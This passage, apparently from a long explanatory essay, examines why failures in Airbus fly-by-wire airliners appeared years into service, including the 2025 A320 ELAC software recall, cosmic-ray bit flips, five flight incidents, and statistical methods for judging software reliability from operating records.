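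The recall covered about 60% of the 9,900 A320-family aircraft in service, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of 2,007 American aircraft needed the change, at a labour cost of $255 each. The job took about three hours of work. On most aircraft, mechanics only had to load the older software, but about 1,000 of the oldest affected aircraft needed different computers, which took longer.

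The table gives Aviation Week's figures for several airlines.

| Airline | Affected aircraft | Progress and disruption |
|---|---|---|
| American Airlines | 209 | Four left to modify on the morning of 29 November |
| IndiGo | 200 | About 75% modified on 28 November, no cancellations |
| Air India and Air India Express | Close to 140 | About a third modified by late 28 November, eight flights delayed |
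| Avianca | 70% of the fleet | Ticket sales closed until 8 December |
| Jetstar and All Nippon Airways | – | About 90 cancelled flights each |

By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work, according to Airbus (2025). In 2001, the French authority had given airlines more than two years to replace the A330's first model of speed probe. The A320 repair was much faster mainly because most aircraft could run an earlier software version on their existing computers.

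### How a particle changes a number

Cosmic rays are fast particles, mostly protons, that reach the Earth from outside the solar system. When they hit atoms high in the atmosphere, they produce showers of other particles, including neutrons. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they pass easily through air and the skin of an aircraft. If a neutron hits the nucleus of a silicon atom in a computer chip, the nucleus recoils through the crystal and creates electric charge along its path. In a memory cell, this charge can turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0.

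Engineers call this a single-event upset, or a bit flip. It usually does no lasting damage, and the error disappears when the computer next writes to that cell.

The effect depends on which binary digit changes. If the digit worth 16 flips, 46 becomes 62. In the angle-of-attack code on Qantas 72, one digit stood for 45 degrees, so flipping it could turn a reading of 2 degrees into 47. Wise suggests that a false angle of attack also caused the JetBlue dive, but the NTSB has not confirmed which value was wrong.

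Bit flips are common at cruising altitude. Dyer, Ryden and colleagues, in *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*, cite a 1996 experiment in which a 4-megabit memory had one bit flip every 200 flight hours, or about ten per gigabyte per hour. If each of 6,000 aircraft had one megabyte of similar memory and flew eight hours a day, the fleet would have almost 500 bit flips daily. The one-megabyte figure is invented and modern chips may behave differently, but if the real rate is close to this, nearly all flips must be harmless or corrected.

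Error-correcting memory handles many bit flips. The simplest error check is a parity bit, an extra bit that records whether the number of ones in a stored value is odd or even. A single flip makes the parity wrong, which reveals the error but not its position. Error-correcting codes use several parity bits, each covering a different overlapping group of bits. The pattern of failed checks identifies the wrong bit, and the memory changes it back.

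Daniels, a software engineer who helped write the main standard for airliner software, points out in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) that this doesn't protect data inside the processor itself. Daniels says designers therefore rely mostly on redundancy, such as a vote among three channels.

Airbus's flight control computers instead rely on paired command and checking channels. Comparing the two channels doesn't show which one is wrong, but when they disagree, another computer can take over. A false command can reach the elevators before the handover, as happened on Qantas 72, and the checking channel may entirely miss an error in a calculation it doesn't repeat.

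Software can add another safeguard. On the A380's landing gear system, Daniels and his colleagues stored three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. If a particle changed one copy, the software could detect the change and restore the copy from the other two.

### The evidence for a bit flip

Airbus reached the radiation explanation by elimination. Its engineers tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulic parts, and ruled out everything except a bit flip, according to *Single Event Upset*, an account from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun. Thales, which makes the ELACs, examined the JetBlue units with NTSB investigators present. Wise reports that Thales found no physical damage.

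One would expect a bit flip to leave the computer undamaged, but also an undiscovered software error or an intermittent electrical fault. The argument therefore depends on how complete Airbus's list of alternatives was, and the company has not published that list. In the Qantas 72 investigation, a particle strike was also the last remaining candidate, but the ATSB did not name it as the cause.

The official investigators have been more cautious than Airbus. The NTSB published its preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. The report mentions a concern Airbus identified about the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor", and does not mention radiation. EASA was equally cautious in its July 2026 directive, which still describes Airbus's assessment as preliminary. The BEA, which represents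 France in the NTSB's investigation, has published only a short notice. As of August 2026, the NTSB had not issued its final report.

Researchers soon questioned whether the Sun had been involved. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, were puzzled by Airbus's reference to "intense" solar radiation, because the aircraft would have met only normal radiation levels that day. Visual Approach (2025), an aviation consultancy, checked satellite measurements of protons from the Sun and found that the period was unusually quiet.

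This is a good objection to a solar flare as the trigger, but not to a bit flip, because cosmic rays arrive all the time. Dyer suggested a cosmic ray in *Struck by a cosmic ray*, and the SIDC considers this the most plausible cause. Airbus's announcement is also compatible with a cosmic ray if read as a statement about what strong solar radiation could do, not about what happened on 30 October.

Visual Approach also noted that no known pitch-downs followed the strong solar storm that reached the Earth on 11 November, before the recall. This is weak evidence against the radiation explanation, because the storm added little exposure. Ryden and Dyer estimate that radiation at cruising altitude briefly reached almost ten times its normal level, and most of it came in the first two hours. Even if every affected aircraft had flown through ten times the normal radiation for two hours, this would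 have equalled only 20 hours of ordinary flying. The fleet flew for four weeks between the JetBlue incident and the recall without another known case.

A much stronger storm could have been dangerous. Dyer and colleagues estimate that a storm like the one in February 1956 would cause about 4,200 bit flips per gigabyte per hour at altitude, roughly 400 times the rate in the 1996 experiment. If a software flaw caused one incident every 100 days across the whole fleet under normal radiation, it would cause one every six hours at 400 times the bit-flip rate, although the radiation would not be equally strong everywhere.

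EASA's certification guidance on bit flips covers only normal radiation levels. It assumes that operators will get some warning of solar flares and can avoid high latitudes, where the radiation is strongest. But according to Dyer and colleagues, the international warning service for aviation issued no radiation alerts on 11 November 2025. Airbus therefore had good reason to act quickly, even if the Sun had nothing to do with the JetBlue incident.

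A more direct test would be to put ELACs running L104 and others running L103+ in a neutron beam and compare how often each version sends a false command to the elevators. If only L104 sent false commands, Airbus's explanation would be much stronger. Dyer and colleagues want such beam tests for all safety-critical systems. In May 2026, Daniels wrote that Airbus had released no further information about the cause.

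### A new weakness in an old aircraft

EASA describes the problem as "a susceptibility introduced by a software update". According to Airbus, the weakness is absent from earlier ELAC B software and from all software for the ELAC E, another model of the computer. If this is right, the latent fault entered A320s only when airlines installed L104, and was not part of the original design. Particles had been striking the A320's computers since 1988, but the earlier software had kept the resulting errors from becoming dangerous. In the Qantas 72 case, by contrast, the flawed filter had been in the A330 since certification.

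The repair also suggests that the fault was in the software. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among safety engineers, one participant suggested that either the hardware used with L104 was more sensitive to particles, or L104 took actions in certain states that L103+ did not. On many aircraft, mechanics loaded L103+ into the same computers, so the chips remained as sensitive as before. If the repair works on those aircraft, the second explanation is more likely.

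In Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025), the physicist Mathew Owens similarly argues that software can hardly change how particles interact with a chip, so the older software presumably keeps the resulting glitch from becoming serious.

Airbus has not explained what L104 changed. It linked the version in its alert to a programme called "Safety Beyond Standard", so the update was probably meant to make the aircraft safer. The recall covered all newer-generation aircraft with L104. It covered older-generation ones only if they had upturned wingtips called sharklets, or an active load alleviation function, which uses the control surfaces to reduce the strain on the wings. The danger therefore seems to have depended on the aircraft's configuration as well as the software. The corrupted value may have belonged to a function that only these aircraft use, or a sudden elevator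 movement may bring them closer to their structural limits than it would other A320s.

Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channel did not cross-check, and that its software lacked safeguards such as triple copies of critical data. He acknowledges that this is a guess, but it would explain how an error in one computer could reach the elevators and why going back to L103+ should help.

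There is a little evidence that the weakness might be older than L104. Dyer and colleagues mention perhaps three similar events since 2004 in a voluntary reporting system run by NASA, and suspect there may be many more. If any of them happened on an A320 with earlier ELAC software, it would cast doubt on Airbus's claim that only L104 is affected. But Dyer and colleagues do not give the aircraft types or show that radiation was involved, so for now EASA's account has better support.

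The A320's long record with earlier software is therefore little evidence about this fault, but a new version can accumulate flight hours quickly. If 6,000 aircraft each fly eight hours a day, they fly a million hours in three weeks. Even a rare fault may soon appear, but by then thousands of aircraft have the faulty software. Daniels finds it surprising that L104 caused an upset so soon after its release, but nobody can calculate how often the fault occurs without knowing how many hours aircraft have flown with L104.

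## Why these failures appeared late

For each flight, the table shows the number of years that digital fly-by-wire in airliners, the aircraft type, and the part or program that failed had been in service by then.

| Flight | Fly-by-wire | Aircraft type | Failed part or program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72, October 2008 | 20 | 15 (A330) | about 15 (angle-of-attack filter and air data unit) |
| Air France 447, June 2009 | 21 | 15 (A330) | 11 (pitot probe) |
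| Lufthansa 1829, November 2014 | 26 | 26 (A320 family) | unknown (angle-of-attack sensors) |
| AirAsia 8501, December 2014 | 26 | 26 (A320) | about 12 (rudder limiter boards made by the 2002 process) |
| JetBlue 1230, October 2025 | 37 | 37 (A320) | about 2 (L104 software) |

The A330's age runs from its certification, as does the probe's. The ATSB dates the certification of the Qantas air data unit to 1993.

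Of the five failures, the JetBlue pitch-down happened when the technology was oldest, but what failed was newer than in any of the others. The aircraft dated from 2005, according to NTSB Reports, but its flight control software, L104, was far newer. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024), a catalogue of safety upgrades, still marked L104 as new in February 2024.

### New parts in old aircraft

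Airbus has not said which part of L104 a particle could corrupt, but the catalogue lists what the program added. One new function limits how far a pilot can raise the nose in alternate law when the flaps are retracted, which addresses the kind of climb that led to the stall on Air France 447. Another keeps the envelope protections working if both flight augmentation computers fail, which addresses the loss of protection on AirAsia 8501. Airbus names neither accident, but says that lessons from events in service drove the design of such upgrades.

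So the fault behind the 2025 recall was probably introduced with a fix for the failures of 2009 and 2014. Airbus had also written the flawed filter on Qantas 72 as a fix, for a problem found on a test flight. In two of the five cases, then, a safety improvement introduced the weakness.

The recall removed one danger, but airlines that went back to L103+ also lost the new functions. This brought back part of an older danger, at least until a later version was available. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) allows later versions, and Daniels assumes that Airbus will reintroduce the functions in a form that can withstand bit flips.

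Versions of this computer's software before L104 also needed correcting, so an A320 flying in 2025 ran a different program from one flying in 2003. The FAA ordered airlines to replace L80 with L81 on A319s and A320s, and to install L83 or L91 on A321s. It later replaced both orders because it decided that newer versions were necessary. When an analysis of L102 showed that the nose of an A321neo could rise too far in certain manoeuvres, the FAA required new procedures and operating limits.

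Air France 447 fits this explanation only loosely. Fear of Landing's *The Pilots, the Probes, and the AF447 Verdict* describes the Thales probe as very susceptible to ice crystals at high altitude, and EASA's ban on that model after the accident supports this description. But the Thales model was hardly new after 11 years, and it did not introduce the problem, since the Goodrich probe that airlines had to remove earlier had also lost its readings in such conditions.

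### Rare faults in a growing fleet

A fault can also be present from the beginning and stay hidden because aircraft have not flown enough hours to reveal it. The expected number of failures is the rate per hour multiplied by the hours flown. If a fault causes a failure on average once in 10 million flight hours, a fleet flying 100,000 hours a year will average 0.01 failures a year, or one a century. At 4 million hours a year, the average rises to 0.4, or one failure every two and a half years.

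Suppose a fleet grows steadily from the first size to the second over 20 years and flies 41 million hours in total. It should have about four failures, half of them in the last six years, and there is about a one in three chance that it has none in the first ten. The failures tend to come late even though the risk per flight hour never changes.

The air data unit on Qantas 72 had a fault of roughly this rarity. An A330 carries three units, so three known failures in 128 million unit hours work out at one in about 14 million flight hours. But two of the three failures involved the same unit, and the ATSB thought it likely that only a few units had the weakness. If so, the fault took a long time to appear because it had to wait until one of those units was exposed to the right trigger.

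By the same arithmetic, a rare fault can appear quickly in a large fleet. Suppose the number of aircraft with L104 grew steadily from zero in February 2024 to 6,000 at the time of the JetBlue flight, and each flew eight hours a day. Together they would have flown about 15 million hours, and a fault as rare as the one in the Qantas unit would have had about a two in three chance of appearing. Daniels infers from the short time between release and upset that bit flips are relatively common and that most aircraft systems cope with them. He may be right, but the aircraft with L104 could have flown more hours in those twenty months than the A330 fleet did in its first several years.

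In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of defects in nine of the company's large software products. He grouped the defects by their mean time to failure, the average running time before a defect causes a problem. About a third had a mean time of around 5,000 years. Only about 2% had a mean time of five years or less, but these caused most of the trouble users noticed.

Five thousand years of continuous running is about 44 million hours. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft flying eight hours a day covers that in two and a half years. If its software contained a hundred such defects, together they would cause a problem every nine days on average. Most of these problems would presumably be no worse than a false message. Developers also check flight control software far more strictly than IBM checked its products in the 1980s, so the IBM figures do not apply directly to aircraft.

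The general pattern probably carries over. Users soon run into the few frequent defects, and engineers fix them. Many rare defects remain, and each looks new when it appears. A program can therefore keep failing in unfamiliar ways while its overall failure rate falls.

Adams also accounted for the errors that repairs introduce. He concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from a small number of frequent defects found early. For most defects found after long use, a typical user did better to wait until the defect caused a problem before repairing it. This advice suits office computers better than flight controls, where a single failure can kill people. Still, it helps explain why returning to L103+ was an attractive repair, since that version already had a record in service.

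### Why wear-out explains little

Engineers often describe how failure rates change with age using the "bathtub curve". Cohen, in *The Software Bathtub Curve*, describes its three phases. The failure rate starts high and falls as people find and replace defective parts. It then stays low and roughly constant while random failures occur, and finally rises as components near the end of their lives. A common formula for the failure rate at age t is

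h(t) = (β / η) · (t / η)^(β − 1)

where η sets the time scale and β the shape. The rate falls with age if β is less than 1, stays constant if β equals 1, and rises if β is greater than 1. A bathtub curve joins the three cases together.

The bathtub curve describes the age of individual parts, and airlines keep replacing parts and whole aircraft. A failure after 20 years of fly-by-wire airliners therefore does not mean that parts had worn out. The Air France A330 had been in service for only four years, and its probes iced over and then worked again once the ice had melted. The filter on Qantas 72 was software, which does not wear out, so it would have done the same thing on the day Airbus delivered the aircraft.

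AirAsia 8501 is the exception. Cracked solder in its rudder limiter caused faults more and more often during 2014, as expected of a part wearing out. But the faults only triggered a caution message, so wear explains why the crew saw that message four times on one flight, but not how an attempt to clear it ended in a stall.

For software, it makes more sense to think of each version as starting a new curve. It is unknown whether L104 was on the falling part of its curve, because a single incident can't show a trend in the failure rate.

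### Conditions that are harmless apart

Some failures need two conditions that do little harm separately. In the Qantas 72 case, the flawed filter and the faulty air data unit are not known to have moved an aircraft off its path until the unit produced two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. If Airbus is right about the JetBlue flight, aircraft flew safely with L104 until a particle struck in the wrong place, and particles had struck computers with earlier versions without known harm.

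Redundancy can lengthen the wait if it hides the first failure. Suppose one component fails at a rate λ₁ per hour and nobody notices until the next check, which takes place every T hours. If λ₁·T is small, the component is out of action for a fraction of about λ₁·T/2 of the time. If a second component fails at a rate λ₂, the two failures coincide at a rate of about

λ₁ · λ₂ · T / 2

If both components fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and are checked every 100 hours, the rate of double failure is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If they are checked every 10,000 hours, it is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times higher. On the aircraft that flew as Malaysia Airlines 124, the second accelerometer failed four years after the first.

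Such combinations are also hard to foresee. The ATSB cites research showing that people reviewing others' work find it relatively hard to spot omissions. It also describes a method devised by safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which an analyst asks how a system could give an unsafe command, fail to give a necessary one, give one at the wrong time or stop one too soon, and then looks for causes. In early trials it found more hazards than the traditional method, which traces combinations of component failures, but engineers had used it very little by 2011. It might not have prevented the Qantas 72 accident, because Airbus had already identified a false nose-down command as a hazard but missed one of the ways it could arise.

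### Crews and surroundings that change

Reliable automation can also change how people work with it. Mechanics and a captain at AirAsia had repeatedly seen resets clear the rudder limiter fault. That experience made a reset look safe, and someone in the cockpit probably tried one in flight. This change happened within weeks and left a record.

The slower kind is harder to demonstrate. No data show that the Air France pilots' skills had declined, and the lack of high-altitude stall training on protected Airbus aircraft was a decision, not a gradual loss. But that lack could have affected a growing share of crews as older pilots retired. Many of the first A320 pilots had learned to fly airliners without envelope protection, so they had some of the missing experience, unlike the two Air France copilots. This is a plausible reason for a delay of two decades, though the AirAsia captain had a varied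 background and his flight still crashed.

A changed operating environment, another possible explanation, does not clearly fit any of the five cases. Air France 447 is the best candidate, because a change in routes or weather is one possible reason for the unexplained rise in blocked probes in 2008. Radiation was normal on the day of the JetBlue 1230 flight.

The table classifies the five cases by the cause of the delay. All except Qantas 72 are mixed, meaning that more than one cause seems necessary to explain the delay and the causes' order of importance is debatable.

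| Flight | Main cause of the delay | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Two harmless conditions meeting | The second condition was rare and needed many flight hours to appear |
| Air France 447 (mixed) | Training that had adapted to reliable protections | Many safe recoveries before one crew lost control; possibly a changed environment or probe |
| Lufthansa 1829 (mixed) | A rare fault waiting for enough exposure | Matching frozen sensors became dangerous only as the Mach number rose |
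| AirAsia 8501 (mixed) | People who had adapted to a harmless alarm and to reliable protections | Wear in the solder; a reset that was safe on the ground and dangerous in flight |
| JetBlue 1230 (mixed, provisional) | A changed program | A rare particle strike that the earlier software could apparently tolerate |

### Was the lateness only hindsight?

One could object that only the serious response to these failures came late. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that Airbus and Air France knew of deficiencies in the probes before the crash. The French authority had ordered the first probe model removed from the A330 in 2001, when the aircraft type was not quite eight years old, about half its age at the time of the accident. Two TAM pilots had responded to the same fault with violent inputs in 2003.

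The objection is largely right about the probes. It is also fairly strong for Lufthansa 1829, because two sensors had frozen together at Perpignan six years earlier. For AirAsia 8501, its strength depends on which warning is meant. Airbus opened its first file on the cracked solder in 1993, only five years after the A320 entered service, but that file concerned a nuisance fault, and Air France 447 was the more important warning.

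However, a precursor is much easier to recognise after the accident, because airlines and manufacturers receive many reports of faults that never lead to anything worse. A fairer test is whether anyone at the time saw the danger and acted on it. The probes meet this test because Air Caraïbes decided to replace its own before the crash. The 2006 failure of the Qantas unit does not, since nobody at the time saw it as a danger to the flight path. The JetBlue fault has no confirmed precursor, only a few earlier reports that may have been similar.

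So the objection shows that some of these dangers became visible earlier, by six years for the sensors and eight for the probes, but not as early as the introduction of fly-by-wire. Even the earliest of these warnings on the A330 came 13 years after digital fly-by-wire entered service.

These five cases were chosen in hindsight because they came late, so they are not evidence that late failures are more common than early ones. A320s also crashed at Habsheim in 1988, near Bangalore in 1990 and near Strasbourg in 1992, when the type was new.

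### Which causes make the risk rise

A rare fault that was there from the start is more likely to show up as the fleet flies more. Accidents per year may increase as the fleet grows, but the risk per flight hour stays the same until engineers find and repair the fault, and then it falls. The same is true of failures that require two conditions, each harmless alone, as long as neither condition becomes more common. If one does, the risk rises in proportion. For instance, the cracked solder on the AirAsia aircraft gave the crew more occasions to attempt a reset.

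A new part or program can raise the risk immediately. People may not notice the increase at first, because they still treat the old version's good record as evidence that the new one is safe. This kind of increase is also the easiest to reverse, as the return to L103+ showed. A change in the environment can raise the risk even when the aircraft stays the same. If Airbus's explanation is correct, a severe solar storm would have raised the risk for every aircraft flying with L104.

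Adaptation to reliable automation raises the risk more gradually, and the good record contributes to that adaptation. But crews can become less able to take over without accidents increasing, if the automation improves at the same time. Suppose the autopilot hands over to the crew in difficult conditions 10 times per million flight hours, and one crew in 1,000 then loses control. That is one loss of control in 100 million hours. If better equipment halves the number of handovers while the share of crews who lose control doubles, the accident rate stays the same, even though each handover is twice as dangerous.

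## What a long safe record can show

Fly-by-wire airliners had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). This record is strong evidence that such aircraft are safe overall, but much weaker evidence about any single rare failure, and weaker still about software that airlines installed last year.

### What a clean record rules out

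Suppose a certain failure occurs at a constant rate of λ per flight hour, independently of what happened before. The probability that it never occurs in n hours is then e^(−λn). The higher the rate, the luckier a fleet would have to be to avoid it. Statisticians often look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n flights without a particular failure, the 95% upper limit on that failure's rate is about 3/n per flight. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were higher than that, the failure would probably have happened already.

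To show in this way that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, the limit for catastrophic failures, a fleet has to fly about 3 billion hours without one. That would take 6,000 aircraft about 170 years, with each flying eight hours a day. If the failure happens once, the fleet has to fly 4.7 billion hours in total.

The A330 and A340 had flown fewer than 28 million hours before the Qantas 72 accident, with no earlier dive of that kind. That record put the upper bound on the rate of such dives at a little over 10⁻⁷ per hour, so it was slightly too short to show that the fleet met the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for hazardous failures.

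At the one-in-a-billion limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). For 6,000 aircraft flying eight hours a day, the chance is about 40%, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Regulators therefore have good reason to set such a strict limit, even though nobody can confirm by counting failures that a system meets it.

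### Two arguments from 1993

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini asked whether anyone could show such reliability for software before putting it into service. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, asked the same question that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Both pairs concluded that no known method could do this.

Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They assume the chance of failure stays constant and note that the problem gets harder if it doesn't.

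They then examine two shortcuts. One is to record how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and to extrapolate. In an experiment they cite, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

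The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to mishandle the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

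Testing may not reveal this dependence in a reliable system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. A tester who then assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of several hundred. Separate versions can still make an aircraft safer, as Airbus's dissimilar computers probably do, but the benefit is hard to quantify.

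Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the probability that a system with t₀ failure-free hours behind it will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 10,000 and about a one in 100,000 chance of lasting a billion. An observer can be more confident than this only by starting with a more confident belief, which needs its own evidence.

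A developer's past success doesn't provide enough evidence that its next program will be reliable. If a company's last ten flight control programs all proved reliable, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of being reliable too. That is far below the confidence that a limit of one in a billion requires. Repairs also add doubt, because a bad one can make a program worse by an unknown amount. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time.

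At the time, the one-in-a-billion requirement excluded software faults. The guidance for certifying airliner software covered how to write, check and document a program but set no failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini called such methods insufficient. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complain that some people had used their argument to defend the guidance, on the grounds that a regulator shouldn't demand what nobody can prove. Others wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults because they invite self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini still prefer a number, even a disappointing one, because it lets the public see how much confidence the evidence supports. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible, though engineers then have to worry more about whether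 the simulation is accurate.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood also worked on what became the main reply to these arguments, a method called conservative Bayesian inference. It grew out of work by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, whose paper *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* starts from the idea that a safety claim is rarely certain, so engineers should state how confident they are in it.

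Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify such a detailed belief. With the conservative method, an assessor states only a few defensible beliefs, such as being 90% sure that a system is free of a certain kind of fault. Many distributions fit those beliefs, so the assessor works out the conclusion for all of them and keeps the most pessimistic one.

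As an example, let θ be the initial confidence that the system has no such fault, and suppose it has run for t hours without failing. If it does have a fault, let x be the chance that it would have survived those t hours anyway. The probability that it survives k times as long again is

[θ + (1 − θ)·x^(k+1)] / [θ + (1 − θ)·x]

The worst case lies between x close to 0, where the fault would almost certainly have appeared already, and x close to 1, where the fault is too rare to matter soon. With θ = 0.9 and k = 5, the chance of surviving five times as long is lowest at x ≈ 0.69, where it is about 94%. An observer with no initial opinion would put that chance at only one in six.

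Nearly all of the difference comes from the initial 90%, so the assessor needs good grounds for it. A single failure of this kind would also end that confidence, because it would prove that the fault exists. Before October 2008, an engineer could reasonably have been 90% sure that no flaw in the A330's angle-of-attack filter could pitch the aircraft down, but after Qantas 72 the figure was zero until Airbus changed the filter.

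The guarantee covers a multiple of the fleet's past flying hours, and a growing fleet gets through those hours quickly. A fleet of constant size that has flown for 20 years would take another 100 years to fly five times its past hours. If its annual hours had instead doubled every five years and continued to do so, it would take only about 13 years.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021) applies this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. An operator starts small, gains confidence from a period without mishaps, and then expands. This is a sensible way to introduce a new system, but the operator has to keep the system and its use the same while the evidence builds up.

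IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, which few operators can maintain for long. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. They propose that assessors state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. For a repaired system, this confidence should reflect how often similar repairs have made systems worse.

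An old safety record is weaker evidence after a change, even one that probably improved safety. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has driven in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, he can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises that minimum to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds almost nothing, because the main remaining doubt is whether summer is more dangerous.

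These figures depend on the example's assumptions, including that the car's software stays the same. But the levelling off helps explain why the A320's long record with earlier software provided so little evidence about L104.

The method can also require more evidence than other methods. Researchers at RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. If 43 people died over that distance, roughly the number expected at that lower rate, a conservative assessor would want 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods require, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

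### Estimating failure modes nobody has seen

Everything so far concerns failures that someone has already thought of, but most of the failures that surprised the industry were ones nobody had been counting. A record of past incidents can still give a rough estimate of how often new failure modes will appear, based on how many modes have occurred exactly once.

Suppose each failure mode i occurs at its own constant rate λᵢ. The chance that it has not yet appeared after T hours is e^(−λᵢT), so the expected combined rate of all modes still unseen is

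U = Σ λᵢ · e^(−λᵢT)

The chance that mode i has occurred exactly once is λᵢT · e^(−λᵢT). The sum over all modes, T·U, is the expected number of modes seen once, so dividing the observed number by T gives an estimate of U. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing method.

As an invented example, a fleet has had 20 incidents in 10 million flight hours:

| Failure mode | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A | 11 |
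| B | 5 |
| C, D, E and F | 1 each |

Four modes have occurred only once, so unseen modes should cause about four incidents in the next 10 million hours, or one every 2.5 million hours. About one incident in five will be of a new kind. A single unseen mode frequent enough to cause all four incidents would probably have appeared already, since its chance of not occurring in 10 million hours is only about 2%. The total rate more likely comes from many rarer modes.

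Four is a small number, so the true rate could easily be half or twice the estimate. The method also assumes that the aircraft and its use stay the same, that crews report every incident, and that analysts agree on what counts as one mode. If they split mode B into five modes, the estimate more than doubles. Repairs also distort the estimate. If engineers fix every fault after its first appearance, each mode occurs only once, and the method gives the average rate of discovery since the beginning. This is probably too high for the present, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first.

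The calculation also requires records that distinguish between types of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that include each failure of a safety monitor but not whether it was a missed danger or a false alarm. Such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

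The five cases compared earlier are a selection, so they can't be used to estimate how often new failure modes will appear. That would take a complete list of incidents, including the unremarkable ones. Even then, the estimate wouldn't show how dangerous the new failure modes will be.

### Did blocked probes become more common in 2008?

Sometimes the question is whether a known failure has become more frequent. In December 2008 Airbus presented EASA with 17 cases of blocked pitot probes since 2003, nine of them from 2008. A simple test is to calculate how often chance alone would put at least nine of the 17 cases in 2008. This calculation is the author's own, not the investigation's.

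If each case independently has a probability p of falling in 2008, the probability of nine or more is

Σ C(17, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(17 − k), for k from 9 to 17

where C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 17. The result depends heavily on p.

| Assumption about 2008 | p | Chance of nine or more cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same flying hours and reporting as in the other five years | 1/6 | 0.07% |
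| A quarter of all flying hours in the six years | 1/4 | 1.2% |
| Same flying hours, but crews twice as likely to report | 2/7 | 3% |
| A quarter of the flying hours, and crews twice as likely to report | 2/5 | 20% |

Fleet growth alone is a poor explanation. For 2008 to account for a quarter of the hours, the aircraft would have had to fly two-thirds more that year than in an average earlier year, and even then nine cases would be surprising. Better reporting could explain more. Air France crews reported only nine of at least fifteen incidents in 2008 and early 2009, so earlier reporting could have been much worse. If the reporting rate doubled in 2008, and other airlines were similar, crews had earlier reported at most three incidents in ten. Together with fleet growth, that doubling would make the jump unremarkable.

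The test also singles out 2008 because that year looked unusual. If exposure was equal in all six years, the chance that at least one of them would have nine or more cases is six times as high, or 0.4%. This correction is probably too severe, since a safety engineer watches the latest year most closely. Later data provide a better check. A separate list of airline reports to Airbus has three cases from early 2009. At the average rate of the years before 2008, the expected number in three months is less than half a case, and the chance of three or more is below 1%. The increase had apparently lasted, though a lasting improvement in reporting could have produced the same result.

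Finally, the cases may not be independent. One bad storm season can block probes on several flights, and one airline's inquiry can prompt others to search their files. Such clusters make a year with nine cases more likely than the formula implies.

The increase was very probably more than chance, but the counts can't show whether the probes were failing more often per flight hour. Airbus and EASA could have learned more by asking airlines to search their recorded flight data for unreported cases, as Air France did with its own after the accident. They could also have divided the cases by the hours flown each year.

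### Accident rates by aircraft generation

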